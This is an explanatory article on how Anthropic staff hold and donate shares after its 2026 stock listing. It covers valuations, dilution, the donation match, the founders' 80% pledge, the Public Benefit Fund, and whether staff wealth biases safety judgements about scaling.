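# Employee shares, share sales and giving pledges at Anthropic

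## How Anthropic staff hold shares and what the shares became worth

Anthropic is an artificial intelligence company based in San Francisco that develops the Claude family of AI models. Seven people founded it in 2021: Dario Amodei, who is chief executive, his sister Daniela Amodei, who is president, and Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Chris Olah. It had about 5,300 employees by the end of September 2026, and its shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. Nearly all employees hold shares or rights to shares, so the listing made most of the staff rich, at least on paper, including people who decide how large the next model should be and people who test it for danger.

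Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance stockholders' financial interests against the interests of other people the company affects and a stated public purpose. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files with the US securities regulator before it sells shares to the public, states that this purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity.

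Anthropic has long argued that powerful AI carries serious risks and that a careful developer should therefore be the one to build it, as Faisal (2026) summarizes in *Anthropic's IPO Made 5,100 Employees Paper Millionaires*. The argument assumes that somebody will build it anyway. If so, people who study the dangers need leading models to study and revenue to pay for them, and a firm that has fallen behind will have little influence over how the rest of the industry behaves. Commercial success, which on this reasoning helps the safety mission, also raises the price of the shares that staff own.

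### Options, restricted stock and vesting

An equity grant consists of shares, or rights to shares, that an employee receives as part of their pay. Anthropic uses two kinds. A stock option is the right to buy a share at a fixed price, called the exercise price, even if the market price has risen since. A restricted stock unit is a promise to give the employee a free share once they have worked at the company long enough.

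At most companies, options and restricted units behave differently when the share price falls. An option becomes worthless if the price drops below the exercise price, while a restricted unit is always worth one share. At Anthropic the difference has nearly vanished because the exercise prices are so low. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion* (2026) gives an average of $2.91 per share, taken from the final prospectus, the version of the filing that goes to investors. At the listing price of $83, an option with that exercise price is worth $80.09. A 10% fall in the share price would reduce the value of either an option or a restricted unit by $8.30.

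Both kinds of grant vest, meaning that the employee comes to own them in stages, usually over several years, and forfeits the rest by leaving early. *Anthropic’s 7 cofounders are splitting $200 billion almost evenly* (Gerut, 2026) reports that the restricted units in the Amodeis' own 2026 awards pay out in quarterly instalments over several years after the listing, as long as the two stay at the company. On the day of the listing, none of the roughly 1.03 billion restricted units in the final prospectus had yet met their length-of-service condition. At $83 each, those units come to about $85bn.

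Dilution also affects what a grant is worth. When a company issues new shares, each existing holder's fraction of it shrinks. Anthropic (2026) announced that its offering had closed and that it had sold about 1.10 billion new shares to the public and another 313 million to seven technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. These 1.4 billion or so new shares brought the total to roughly 13 billion, so a person who owned 1% of Anthropic before the offering owned about 0.89% afterwards. This did not make the person poorer, because the company received $83 in cash for every new share. But dilution means that the value of the company can grow much faster than the value of a share, and much of the writing about the staff's gains confuses the two.

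Until the listing, even vested shares were hard to sell because, as Anthropic noted in its filing, there was no public market for them. The holder of a private share has to find a buyer who will agree to a price based on little published information, and private companies commonly reserve the right to refuse a transfer. Staff at private companies usually sell through a tender offer, an organised sale at a set price to buyers the company has chosen. The listing brought a public price and many buyers, but also a lock-up, a period in which insiders may sell only part of their shares.

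### The valuations

Anthropic's value rose about twenty-four-fold in twenty months. The share prices for the funding rounds below come from *Anthropic stock*, a page kept by Forge, a marketplace for private shares. They need adjusting because Anthropic split each share into ten on 17 September 2026, according to Eastmoney (2026), a Chinese financial news site. A share that cost $589.01 in May therefore corresponds to ten shares at $58.90 each.

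| Date | Occasion | Value of the company | Price per share, adjusted for the split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 March 2025 | Series E funding round | $61.5bn | $5.61 |
| 2 September 2025 | Series F funding round | $183bn | $14.10 |
| 12 February 2026 | Series G funding round | $380bn | $25.91 |
| 28 May 2026 | Series H funding round | $965bn | $58.90 |
| 19 November 2026 | Listing price | about $1.5tn (issued shares only: about $1.1tn) | $83.00 |
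| 20 November 2026 | Close of the second trading day | about $1.6tn (issued shares only: about $1.2tn) | $88.91 |
| 24–25 November 2026 | Latest reported trading | not reported | below $83, then up 1.1% |

The figures for the funding rounds are solid. Anthropic (2025) announced the $183bn, and Anthropic also put the $965bn in the headline of its announcement of the May round. GIC (2026), the Singaporean state investor that co-led the February round, published the $380bn. Forge's figure for March 2025 matches the one in *Here’s who’s getting the richest from Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

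The $1.5tn valuation comes from journalists, whose figures disagree. Anthropic's (2026) pricing announcement gave the $83 share price and the number of shares on sale, but no value for the whole company. *Anthropic's IPO is set to make the average employee worth over $40 million* (Fore, 2026) gives $1.5tn at the listing price, and *Anthropic float a windfall for staff with stock options* (The Queenslander, 2026) gives $1.4tn. *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic's record IPO* (Cameron, 2026) gives $1.27tn at the end of the first day, even though the share price had risen to $97.17 by then.

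The valuation is lower at the higher share price because the two valuations count different numbers of shares. A value of $1.27tn at $97.17 a share implies about 13.1 billion shares, while $1.5tn at $83 implies about 18.1 billion. The smaller number is evidently the shares that Anthropic has issued. The larger one must also include shares that it has promised or set aside, of which staff options and restricted units account for 2.8 billion. Cameron appears to use both counts in a single sentence, describing the company as briefly worth over $2tn and closing at $1.27tn. That would be a fall of more than a third, but the share price had fallen by only about a sixth from its level earlier in the day.

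The $1.5tn figure is better for comparing the listing with the earlier rounds, because the funding-round valuations also include promised shares. (The $965bn valuation of May 2026 implies 16.4 billion shares, well above the number in issue even six months later.) The lower figure is the right one for the company's size on the stock market. Quiroz-Gutierrez put it at around $1.1tn on 20 November, with the shares at about $85 that afternoon. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) gives the close that evening as $88.91. Faisal reported that the price dipped below $83 the following Tuesday and recovered slightly on the Wednesday. Anyone who had bought in the first hour of trading, at $111.50 or more, had lost about a quarter of their money within a week.

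### A grant made in March 2025

Suppose an engineer joined Anthropic in March 2025 and received 10,000 restricted stock units. Investors were then paying $56.09 a share, so the grant was worth about $561,000. It was worth $1.41m by the September 2025 round, $2.59m by February 2026 and $5.89m by May. The split in September 2026 turned the 10,000 units into 100,000 without changing their total value. At the listing price of $83, they were worth $8.3m, 14.8 times the starting value.

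Using the growth in the company's valuation instead would overstate what the shares became worth by $5.4m. The valuation rose by a factor of 24.4 over those twenty months, from $61.5bn to $1.5tn, which would turn $561,000 into $13.7m. But the number of shares, issued and promised, also rose from about 11 billion to about 18 billion, as Anthropic sold stock to investors and granted it to new staff. Much of the growth in the company's value belongs to those newer holders.

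How much of the $8.3m the engineer owned by the listing depends on the vesting schedule. On a four-year schedule with quarterly instalments, which is common in the industry, six of the sixteen instalments would have vested, giving the engineer 37,500 shares worth $3.1m before tax. The other 62,500, worth $5.2m, would vest only if the engineer stayed. If the grant had been options at the average exercise price of $2.91, the total would be slightly lower, at $8.0m after paying $291,000 to exercise all 100,000.

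The starting value is probably a little too high. Investors in the funding rounds bought preferred shares, which entitle them to get their money back first if the company is sold or wound up. Staff receive ordinary shares, which valuers usually price lower before a company lists. The engineer's true gain would therefore be somewhat more than 14.8 times.

The value of the holding also became volatile. Private shares never seem this volatile because nobody quotes a daily price for them. The share price fell by $8.26 between the close on 19 November and the close on 20 November, so the engineer's 100,000 units lost $826,000 in value, more than the whole grant had been worth when it was made.

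### How much the staff hold, and who holds most of it

The most commonly quoted figure for the staff as a whole is $232bn, or about $44m for each of 5,300 employees. The seven founders may account for most of that total, since they are worth about $20bn each. If the $232bn includes their roughly $139bn, the average for everyone else would be under $18m.

According to EconoTimes, the figure is the sum of 1,774,342,693 shares under option and 1,026,660,010 restricted units, multiplied by $83. It excludes shares that people already own outright, which make up almost all of the founders' wealth. According to Gerut, each founder held between 231 million and 244 million shares before the offering, of which only 2,185,400 were options and 639,500 were restricted units due to vest shortly after it. For all seven founders together, those awards come to about $1.6bn at the listing price, and awards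 with later vesting dates might double that. Subtracting $3bn for the founders still leaves an average of about $43m for the remaining staff.

The $232bn therefore excludes the founders' fortunes, so they do not inflate the average. The average is a poor guide for other reasons. It does not subtract tax or the $5.2bn that staff would have to pay to exercise their options, and it includes restricted units that people have yet to earn. It probably also includes some options that belong to former employees, although the total is divided by the number of current ones. These errors make the average too high, but it also omits shares that non-founders have already acquired and kept, which could be a lot for people who joined early. Nobody outside the company can say how far these errors cancel out.

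An average is misleading mainly because the holdings are so unequal. Anthropic published totals but no breakdown by employee, so every statement about the distribution is an estimate. Cameron cites model-based estimates from the website Hill.com, which had reached the press through CNN, that nearly all employees hold shares worth more than $1m, up to 2,800 hold more than $10m, and 600 early employees hold more than $100m. According to Fore, the business channel CNBC put the last group at 400 or more. The two figures do not strictly contradict each other, but "at least 400" is the safer one to quote.

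None of the reports gives the median holding, but these estimates allow a rough guess. If about 2,800 of 5,300 people hold more than $10m, the person in the middle holds not much more than $10m. The average is about four times that because a few hundred people hold far more, mostly as a result of joining earlier. In May 2023 investors paid the equivalent of $1.12 for a share, and by the listing a grant from that month had grown 74-fold, while a grant from May 2026 had grown by 41%. Two researchers doing the same work may therefore have fortunes that differ by a factor of fifty.

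The median Anthropic employee has $10m tied to the company's share price, so a 10% fall would cost them about $1m. For most people at most firms, a bad year for the shares means a smaller bonus.

### Who decides, and what each stands to gain or lose

Scaling means training ever larger and more capable AI models with ever more computing power. Investors have bought Anthropic shares expecting the company to keep scaling. In Anthropic's announcement of its May 2026 fundraising, finance chief Krishna Rao said the money would help it "stay at the research frontier". Deciding to train the next model later, or to hold back one that is ready, could therefore change the share price, and the people with a say in such decisions stand to gain or lose very different amounts.

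Of Anthropic's staff, the founders hold the most shares. They run the company day to day and control 50.1% of the general shareholder vote through a jointly owned entity in which each has one vote. After the offering each held between 237 million and 241 million shares, by Quiroz-Gutierrez's count, and had sold about 3.38 million for some $280m. The seven founders were apparently the only existing holders who sold in the offering, since their combined sales match the 23.6 million shares that existing holders sold. A 10% fall from the listing price would reduce the value of each founder's shares by about $2bn. All seven have promised to give away 80% of their shares. The pledge is not legally binding, but if they keep it, the same fall would reduce each founder's own fortune by about $400m.

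The trustees of the Long-Term Benefit Trust have no financial stake in Anthropic, so they neither gain nor lose when the share price moves. According to Zinner, the trust elects four of the seven directors, and shareholders elect the other three in a general vote. Some directors do have a financial stake, including Daniela Amodei, who chairs the board, and Dario Amodei.

The rest of the staff fall between the two. Few of them decide when to train a model, but they run the tests, write up the results and judge which ones are alarming enough to take to a manager. Before the listing, Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) reported a plan to give employees a special class of stock with tie-breaking votes on some corporate matters. In the filing this became Class E stock, which carries no claim on profits but gives its holders a vote on a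 limited set of questions. Acting together, the founders and employees may be able to overrule the trust, whose members, unlike them, have no money at stake. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz concluded that the two groups have this power after a close reading of the filing, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026).

When caution could lower the share price, do the founders, researchers and testers who hold these shares judge the risks differently than they would with no money at stake? If so, does giving shares away, selling them, or having joined for the mission do enough to offset this?

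## How the donation match and the founders' pledge work

An Anthropic employee who gives shares to charity can have the company add shares of its own to the gift. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) reports that about half of the staff take part in this donation match. The founders' promise to give away 80% of their shares is separate from the match, and in October 2026 the company also set aside 5% of its shares in a fund for public purposes. Press reports tend to combine these into one very large charitable sum, although the money comes from different people in each case and some of them could still change their minds.

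### From a pledge to a gift

For most of Anthropic's history, new employees could pledge part of their equity grant to charity when they joined, before anyone knew what the grant would be worth. Someone who joined in May 2023 and pledged half of a $200,000 grant was promising shares then valued at $100,000. By the listing, those shares were worth $7.4m.

Employees cannot donate shares until the shares vest, so someone who leaves early has fewer to give and Anthropic has less to match. While Anthropic was private, a gift probably also needed the company's consent, as a sale would have.

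Shares often go first to a donor-advised fund, which is an account at a charity known as the sponsor. The sponsor becomes the legal owner of the shares, and the donor cannot take the money back or spend it on themselves. The donor can recommend which other charities should get the money and when, and sponsors nearly always agree. AsiaOne's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026) names Daffy as one of the donor-advised fund providers that Anthropic works with.

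Anthropic matches the gift with Class N stock, according to AsiaOne. These shares carry no vote but have the same claim on profits as the Class A shares that trade on the Nasdaq. Anthropic says in its filing that Class N shares generally become Class A shares when sold to an unaffiliated buyer. A charity can therefore expect to sell its matching shares at the market price.

A donation becomes irrevocable when the shares are transferred to the fund. Until then, the employee has only made a promise, and how binding it is depends on the wording of the plan. Much of the pledged stock has evidently not been transferred yet. Most holders are under a lock-up of up to 180 days, which runs to the middle of May 2027 but could end sooner, after Anthropic reports its first-quarter results. The lock-up covers gifts as well as sales, so many employees cannot yet give away most of their shares.

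### The old terms and the new

The match depends on when an employee joined. People who joined by 2024 could pledge up to half of their grant, and Anthropic promised to add three shares for every share they gave. For people hired from 2025 onwards, Anthropic adds one share for each share given, on up to a quarter of the grant. Employees who had joined and pledged under the old terms kept them. According to Canelakes, the plan documents that Anthropic filed before the listing contain both ratios, with the three-for-one match going to longer-serving staff.

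Suppose two employees each have a grant worth $10m and each pledge as much as Anthropic will match.

| | Joined by 2024, gives half | Joined later, gives a quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Employee gives | $5m | $2.5m |
| Anthropic adds | $15m | $2.5m |
| Charities receive | $20m | $5m |
| Employee keeps, before tax | $5m | $7.5m |

The early hire gives up twice as much as the later one, and charities receive four times as much from the early hire's pledge. Either could give more, but Anthropic would not match the excess. The company matches shares with shares, so all the dollar amounts change with the share price. If the price halved before the transfer, charities would receive $10m from the early hire's pledge, and the early hire would keep $2.5m.

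Anthropic appears to have given no public reason for cutting the match. The most likely reason is cost. Under the old terms, a $10m grant could oblige the company to issue another $15m of shares to charities, so an employee who pledged the maximum would cost shareholders two and a half times as much as a colleague who pledged nothing. Under the new terms, Anthropic can owe at most $2.5m on the same grant, a sixth as much. Shareholders also benefited from the timing, since most of the rise in the share price came after the cut.

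The older terms still account for most of the money. On the first day of trading, with the share price at about $95, the technology news site TechCrunch estimated that employees had pledged about $23bn in shares and that Anthropic would add roughly $53bn, an average of 2.3 matching shares for each share pledged. Since the old terms match three for one and the new terms one for one, that average implies that about two thirds of the pledged shares come from people on the old terms.

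TechCrunch's figures also imply that employees have pledged about 240 million shares, which is less than 9% of the 2.8 billion staff options and restricted units. If the half of the staff who take part had average holdings and had all pledged up to their caps, the share pledged would be between 12.5% and 25%. Either many participants pledged less than they could, or the people with the largest holdings took part less often, or the 240 million estimate is too low. Anthropic knows which, but readers can't tell from the public figures.

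### Why the money may take years to reach a charity

US law sets no deadline or annual minimum for payouts from a donor-advised fund, although some sponsors have their own rules about idle accounts. By contrast, a private foundation, the usual vehicle for a very rich family's giving, must distribute roughly 5% of its assets each year. An employee could move shares into a donor-advised fund in 2027, take the tax deduction for that year, and recommend the first grant in 2040.

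Employees still have reason to use a fund, because it lets them complete the gift first and choose charities later. Choosing well takes time that people at a fast-growing company may not have. Adam Nash, who runs Daffy, told the Associated Press that he expects people in AI to give sooner than earlier donors did, because they can already see the technology's effects. Kumar Garg, the president of Renaissance Philanthropy, which matches donors with scientific projects, warned in the same story that spending charitable money is hard and doesn't happen automatically.

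### The tax advantage of giving shares

An employee who donates shares directly avoids the tax on the gain that they would owe if they sold the shares and donated the proceeds. If they have held the shares for more than a year, they can also deduct the full market value from their taxable income, including the untaxed gain. Gifts to a donor-advised fund qualify because the fund's sponsor is a public charity.

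If an early employee exercised options long ago at $2.91 a share, when the shares were worth little more than that, and now owns $1m of stock at the listing price, their gain is about $965,000. If they sold, federal capital gains tax at the top rate of 23.8% would take about $230,000, leaving $770,000 to give. California would take up to another 13.3% of the gain, reducing the gift to about $642,000. If the employee gives the shares directly, the charity gets the full $1m, which is 30% more than after federal tax alone and 56% more than after federal tax and California's top rate. A news summary from AllMind puts the benefit to charities at up to 40%, which is about right for a donor in a state with moderate taxes.

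Donors can deduct gifts of appreciated shares worth up to 30% of their income each year, and can carry the excess forward for five more years. Congress tightened the rules from January 2026, so donors can now deduct only the part of their giving that exceeds 0.5% of their income, and each dollar deducted saves people in the top 37% tax bracket at most 35 cents. A donor with an income of $4m who gave $1m of shares could deduct $980,000 and save about $343,000.

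For some early employees, the match and the tax rules together make giving very cheap. The early hire who gives $5m of a $10m grant would have made about $3.2m after federal and Californian tax by selling those shares instead, assuming they also cost $2.91 each. The federal deduction is worth up to $1.75m, but using all of it takes nearly $17m of income over six years. A donor with that much income would end up about $1.5m worse off than if they had sold the shares, while charities would receive $20m.

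Few employees will do this well, especially if they are paid in restricted units. The US taxes the full value of a restricted unit as pay when the employee receives the share. The share has no untaxed gain at that point, so donating it avoids tax on a gain only if the price rises afterwards. An employee who donates the share within a year of receiving it can deduct no more than its value on the day they received it.

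### Who pays for the match

Anthropic matches donations by creating new shares and giving them away, so it spends no cash. Unlike the shares sold in the listing, these bring in no money, so the dilution leaves existing shareholders poorer.

TechCrunch's $53bn figure corresponds to about 560 million shares, against roughly 13 billion in issue. Issuing all of them would reduce every other shareholder's stake by about 4%. Someone with $10m of Anthropic shares would therefore have about $400,000 more if there were no match, and the same is true of employees who pledged nothing. Shareholders may recover part of this if the match helps Anthropic hire people who would otherwise have gone elsewhere or asked for larger grants.

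Accounting rules require the company to record the value of donated shares as an expense even though it pays no cash. Before the listing, Anthropic showed prospective investors a charge of more than $660m for the six months from October 2025 to March 2026, as Weinberg reported in *Anthropic’s Big Charity Bill for Shareholders*. The charge for the whole of 2025 was $540m. Because both figures include the last three months of 2025, the total for the fifteen months to March 2026 is between $660m and $1.2bn.

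These sums look small beside $53bn, partly because the share price was much lower at the time. At the prices investors paid in September 2025 and February 2026, $660m corresponds to between 25 million and 47 million shares, which would be worth between $2.1bn and $3.9bn at the listing price. Those shares are still less than a tenth of the 560 million in TechCrunch's estimate. If that estimate is roughly right, Anthropic had recorded only a small part of the match's eventual cost by the spring of 2026, and later charges will be far larger.

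### OpenAI's slower scheme

OpenAI staff have found it much harder to donate shares. OpenAI allowed donations in limited rounds in 2021 and 2022 and made at least one exception in 2023, according to AllMind. It then told staff that another round would follow a sale of shares to the Japanese investor SoftBank. They waited about 18 months, according to HR Grapevine's *OpenAI (finally) resumes program allowing staff to donate equity to charity* (2025).

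OpenAI said it needed the restrictions to keep tight control over who owns its shares, because it began as a nonprofit and still had a nonprofit parent. Most private companies want some control of this kind, but donors who gave up waiting, sold shares and donated the cash had to pay tax on the gain first.

OpenAI began letting staff donate shares in November 2025, after years of delay. *OpenAI is finally letting employees donate their equity to charity* (Field, 2025) describes a memo, seen by Field, in which OpenAI's equity team told current and former employees that those with eligible shares could take part. The article also reports growing frustration among staff over the delay.

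A share sale the month before had given some of them a reason to donate. The Currency reported that OpenAI let each person sell up to $30m of shares, and that about 75 people reached that limit. Some of the 75 put their remaining shares into donor-advised funds. They could not have sold those shares in that round, so they gave up less immediate cash than the value of the gifts suggests.

OpenAI reportedly lets staff donate shares but does not match their donations with shares of its own. Its scheme also leads staff to decide later. An OpenAI employee who joined in 2019 with a six-figure grant had to wait for a round to open, by which time the grant could be worth millions, whereas many of Anthropic's early staff made their pledges when the shares were still cheap and the company might have failed.

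### The founders' pledge

Anthropic's founders announced their pledge in January 2026, when Dario Amodei published an essay on the risks of AI. He warned of "a level of wealth concentration that will break society" and argued that people who get rich from AI have a duty to deal with its economic consequences. At the time, Fortune (2026) described the pledge as covering 80% of the founders' wealth, and Forbes estimated each founder's fortune at about $3.7bn. That would have made the pledge worth about $21bn in total.

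In its filing nine months later, Anthropic said that the founders "have each pledged to dedicate 80% of their personal equity" in the company to philanthropic causes. The seven founders together held about 1.69 billion shares. In *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (2026), Sataua calculated that 80% of those shares were worth $79.4bn at the price from the May 2026 funding round. At the listing price of $83, they were worth $112bn. The founders had pledged nothing more in the meantime, but because the pledge is a percentage, its value grew with the share price. So did the value of the 20% they plan to keep, now worth about $4bn for each of them.

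The founders' public pledges are not legally binding. Anthropic describes them in the filing as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. The founders have set no dates and named no recipients, and they may give through charities, private foundations, donor-advised funds or other vehicles. Employees who have already moved shares into a donor-advised fund, by contrast, cannot take them back.

The wording also leaves unclear whether a promise to give away 80% of one's equity covers cash from shares already sold, such as the nearly $2bn that the founders raised in the offering. This hardly matters so far, since those sales came to 1.4% of their holdings, but it would matter a good deal if the founders sold large amounts before they began to give.

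They cannot do much of either for some months. Their lock-up lasts up to a year from 18 November 2026, twice as long as most other holders' lock-up. It could end earlier, after Anthropic reports its results for the third quarter of 2027, and some of their shares may be released after about 180 days.

Anthropic does not match the founders' gifts. If it matched them on the terms it gave early employees, the founders could pledge half of their 1.69 billion shares for matching, and the company would owe charities about 2.5 billion new shares, worth $210bn at the listing price. Issuing them would dilute other holders by about 16%.

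Keeping the pledge would reduce the founders' power very little. Sataua notes that a founder keeps a say in the founders' joint 50.1% vote as long as they retain 2% of the Class A shares they held at the listing. For a typical founder, that is fewer than five million shares, worth about $400m. A founder could give away 98% of their stake, well over what they have promised, and still help decide how the controlling vote is cast.

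### The company's own fund

The Anthropic Public Benefit Fund holds shares that never belonged to any employee. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) announced the fund on 18 October 2026, a month before the listing, with an initial commitment of 5% of the company's shares. This was 846.8 million shares, worth about $70bn at the listing price. The 5% is calculated from a total that includes promised shares, as are the funding-round valuations.

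The fund is a limited liability company that Anthropic owns outright. Anthropic chose this form over a registered charity so that it could switch between different kinds of giving, such as large donations to established nonprofits and direct payments to particular groups of people, perhaps including workers whom AI leaves worse off. It has ruled out using the fund's shares for lobbying or political donations. This flexibility comes with weaker separation from the company than in a donor-advised fund, whose sponsor is an independent charity with its own legal duties. Anthropic will control the Public Benefit Fund's shares until the fund gives them away. It has published no timetable for giving them away and has promised to say more about the fund's governance in the coming months.

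The Public Benefit Fund is easy to confuse with employees' own giving because the most widely reported estimate of Anthropic's giving combines them. TechCrunch arrived at $156bn by adding the employees' pledges, the company's match and the fund, all valued at about $95 a share. The fund makes up about $80bn of that total and the match another $53bn. Only $23bn, or 15%, would come from employees' own holdings. The estimate does not include the founders' $112bn.

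The board can choose to add another 2% of the company's shares to the fund for every 50% rise in Anthropic's value above a set baseline. TechCrunch reported that the baseline is the listing price. If so, the next 2% would become available at about $124.50 a share, some 40% above the close on 20 November. At that price, the fund's existing shares would be worth about $105bn, and the extra 2% would add roughly $45bn.

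## The view that staff wealth pushes the company to keep scaling

The donation match, the founders' pledge and the company's fund are all worth more when Anthropic's share price rises, and most employees will have millions of dollars in shares left after any gift. Critics think this gives the staff a conflict of interest, because someone who would lose a fortune if Anthropic stopped training larger models may be a poor judge of whether it should stop.

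The more careful critics accept that Anthropic's staff take the dangers of AI seriously, but argue that this much money would still affect their judgement. Evidence about AI risk is hard to interpret, so a researcher who wants a model to be safe enough to release can usually find a plausible reason to think it is.

### Who blames the shares and who blames the race

*Pay Risk Evaluators in Cash, Not Equity*, a post that was circulating by September 2024 on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write, makes the argument most directly. Nearly all staff at AI companies, including those who decide whether a new model is safe to release, receive much of their pay in equity. That equity would probably lose value if the company stopped releasing models. Anyone whose job is to warn that a model is dangerous therefore "risks personally losing huge sums of money if they do". The post proposes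 paying those people in cash.

*EA as a Moloch nobody chose*, an essay on the effective altruism movement's discussion site, is mostly about where Anthropic's staff will donate. It also predicts that thousands of employees with different views will come to think somewhat more alike, because they share a financial interest in the company's success as well as colleagues, advisers and sources of information.

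Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher, openly accepted the conflict when he joined Anthropic in November 2025 to help design Claude's character. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025), he put the chance that this technology destroys humanity's future in double digits and said Anthropic could play an important part in such a disaster. He still planned to take the shares, at least for now. He wanted to donate some of the money, and he also gave weight to his own freedom, security and family.

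Jacob Coxon's resignation brought the subject to a much larger audience. Coxon had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model. He quit on 8 September 2026 with a post on X that drew more than 115 million views. *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic* (Revkin, 2026) reproduces the post, in which Coxon accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives".

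Coxon blamed the race in his post and did not mention pay. He wrote that people at Anthropic understand the stakes but believe that nobody else will act responsibly and that they must therefore get there first. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* explains that he considered the safety work inadequate to the pressure around it, though he did not call it a sham.

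The next day, Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026) reported that Coxon had worked at Anthropic for four months, and that employees must stay for six before any shares vest. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he said. He still owns shares in OpenAI, but his post attacked OpenAI as well. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he worried that a company under pressure to race would eventually have to cut corners.

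Joe Benton, who had left Anthropic's safety team about two weeks before Coxon quit, gave much the same diagnosis. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) wrote, "Competition pushes every frontier company to underinvest in safety." He added that many of his friends in safety research feel trapped because less conscientious people will take their place if they stop. Benton was moving to METR, an independent organization that tests AI systems for danger.

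On 8 October 2026 Yoshua Bengio, one of the pioneers of deep learning, the method behind today's AI, called on researchers who put safety first to leave the leading companies. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026), he granted that insiders have far more information and resources than the public. But he argued that safety work inside the companies is failing to slow a dangerous race, partly because it sometimes conflicts with their main goal of making the next model easier to ship. He listed shareholders and profit among the pressures on chief executives, along with the belief of each American company that it must beat China and its domestic rivals. (Bengio has an interest of his own here, since he founded LawZero, a non-profit AI laboratory that wants to recruit the people who leave.)

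Bengio also said that for years he played down colleagues' warnings about AI, "believing what I needed to believe" so that he could carry on with research he loved. His account supports the idea that sincere experts can misjudge AI risk for private reasons. It also shows that the reason need not be a large shareholding, since the one he gives is attachment to his life's work.

The people who resigned mainly blame the race between AI companies, while those who mainly blame staff shares are mostly forum writers. The two explanations are compatible. The usual case for continuing is that someone less careful would otherwise get there first. That may be true, but a shareholder in Anthropic has less reason to look for flaws in it, because it is also the conclusion that makes them richest. In January, Bengio told Fortune (2026) that OpenAI and Anthropic believe they must stay at the frontier to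 do anything positive with AI, and that competitive pressure shapes how they see themselves.

### How caution could cost the staff money

Anthropic's share price rests mostly on investors' expectation that the company will grow and earn much larger profits. Mowshowitz puts its revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8bn, with an adjusted operating margin of 11%. Over a full year at that rate, Anthropic would take in about $67bn and make an operating profit of about $7.4bn. At the listing price, its issued shares were worth about 16 times that revenue and nearly 150 times that profit.

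The expected growth depends in turn on better models. Revenue grew by 45% in the third quarter, which Mowshowitz considered disappointing for Anthropic, and prediction-market estimates of the company's value fell by about 4%. He thought the fall was small because traders already knew that Anthropic's models had lost ground to competitors' models. He also interprets the share filing to mean that the core business plan is "closing the loop", meaning AI that improves itself, and that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it fails.

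A pause would delay the growth, and Anthropic could lose some of it to a competitor. Suppose investors discount future profits by 12% a year. If every future profit arrived six months late and nothing else changed, the company would be worth about 5.5% less, and an employee with $10m in shares would lose about $550,000. The loss could be much bigger if customers moved to OpenAI or Google during the pause and did not come back. Anthropic has also committed to buying roughly $800bn of computing power, by Mowshowitz's estimate, and had $131bn on hand. A long pause would make those bills harder to pay.

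This arithmetic helps explain why companies prefer to slow down together. If every leading developer paused for six months, Anthropic's shareholders would bear the cost of the delay, but the company would lose few customers. Mowshowitz concluded from the filing that Anthropic would not slow its development alone, but a month later Dario Amodei announced that the next model would be delayed by at least six weeks.

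A public warning could also lower the share price by frightening customers or prompting regulation, but it would have to be fairly specific. Coxon's post reached an enormous audience in September, and in November investors still paid $83 a share, 41% more than in May. The price might have been higher without the post, but its general warning that AI could kill everyone evidently did not ruin the listing. A tester who announced that a particular Claude model was unsafe to sell would probably lower the price far more.

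The prospect of such losses could influence decisions in four ways. An employee could knowingly put their own wealth before safety. A sincere employee could underestimate a danger without noticing why. Another could see the danger but keep quiet about it. People who objected could also leave, so that the remaining staff would object less.

### Deliberate self-interest

Of the ways staff wealth could affect decisions about scaling, deliberate self-interest is the easiest to understand and has the least public evidence. None of the critics above gives an example of an Anthropic employee who knowingly accepted a danger to protect the value of their shares.

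Carlsmith nevertheless takes this possibility seriously. He distinguishes bias, which leads people to a wrong belief about a risk, from a simpler conflict of interest, in which they see the risk correctly but what is best for a shareholder is not best for the world. He says he cares about his own interests as well as other people's, so he does not assume he is immune. He notes that the problem is worst for the leadership, because they own the most shares and have the most influence.

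Dario Amodei appears to have a related worry. *Anthropic candidates face blunt money question* (Axios, 2026) cites a person familiar with the matter who said Amodei has questioned whether newer employees are joining for the right reasons. *Anthropic's potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires* (Fore, 2026) describes the same concern as one about keeping people who are genuinely committed to the mission. Amodei's doubts are weak evidence of how many employees put money first, but they suggest that the concern is not limited to outsiders.

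### Biased judgement by sincere people

Psychologists and economists have much better evidence that a stake can change what honest people believe. *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) reviews a series of experiments on this. Pairs of participants read the same material from a real Texas lawsuit in which a motorcyclist sued a car driver for $100,000. One played the plaintiff and the other the defendant. Before negotiating, each privately guessed how much a judge had awarded in the case, and the experimenters paid a bonus for a guess within $5,000 of the answer.

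The plaintiffs' guesses were about $14,500 higher on average than the defendants', even though both sides had read the same pages and had a reason to be accurate. The bias also cost them money, because pairs whose guesses were further apart were less likely to settle, and the experimenters charged pairs that didn't settle.

Another version of the experiment suggests that the bias arises as people read the evidence, because they give more weight to whatever supports their own side. When participants learned their role before reading the material, their guesses differed by about $18,600 and 28% of pairs failed to settle, compared with about $6,900 and 6% when they learned it afterward.

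Anthropic's staff are like the participants who knew their role first, because they receive shares on joining and then read years of test results as shareholders. Carlsmith takes some comfort from having published his main views on AI risk before he joined, and the experiment suggests he is right to. But we can't tell from his earlier views how he will read evidence about models that did not exist at the time.

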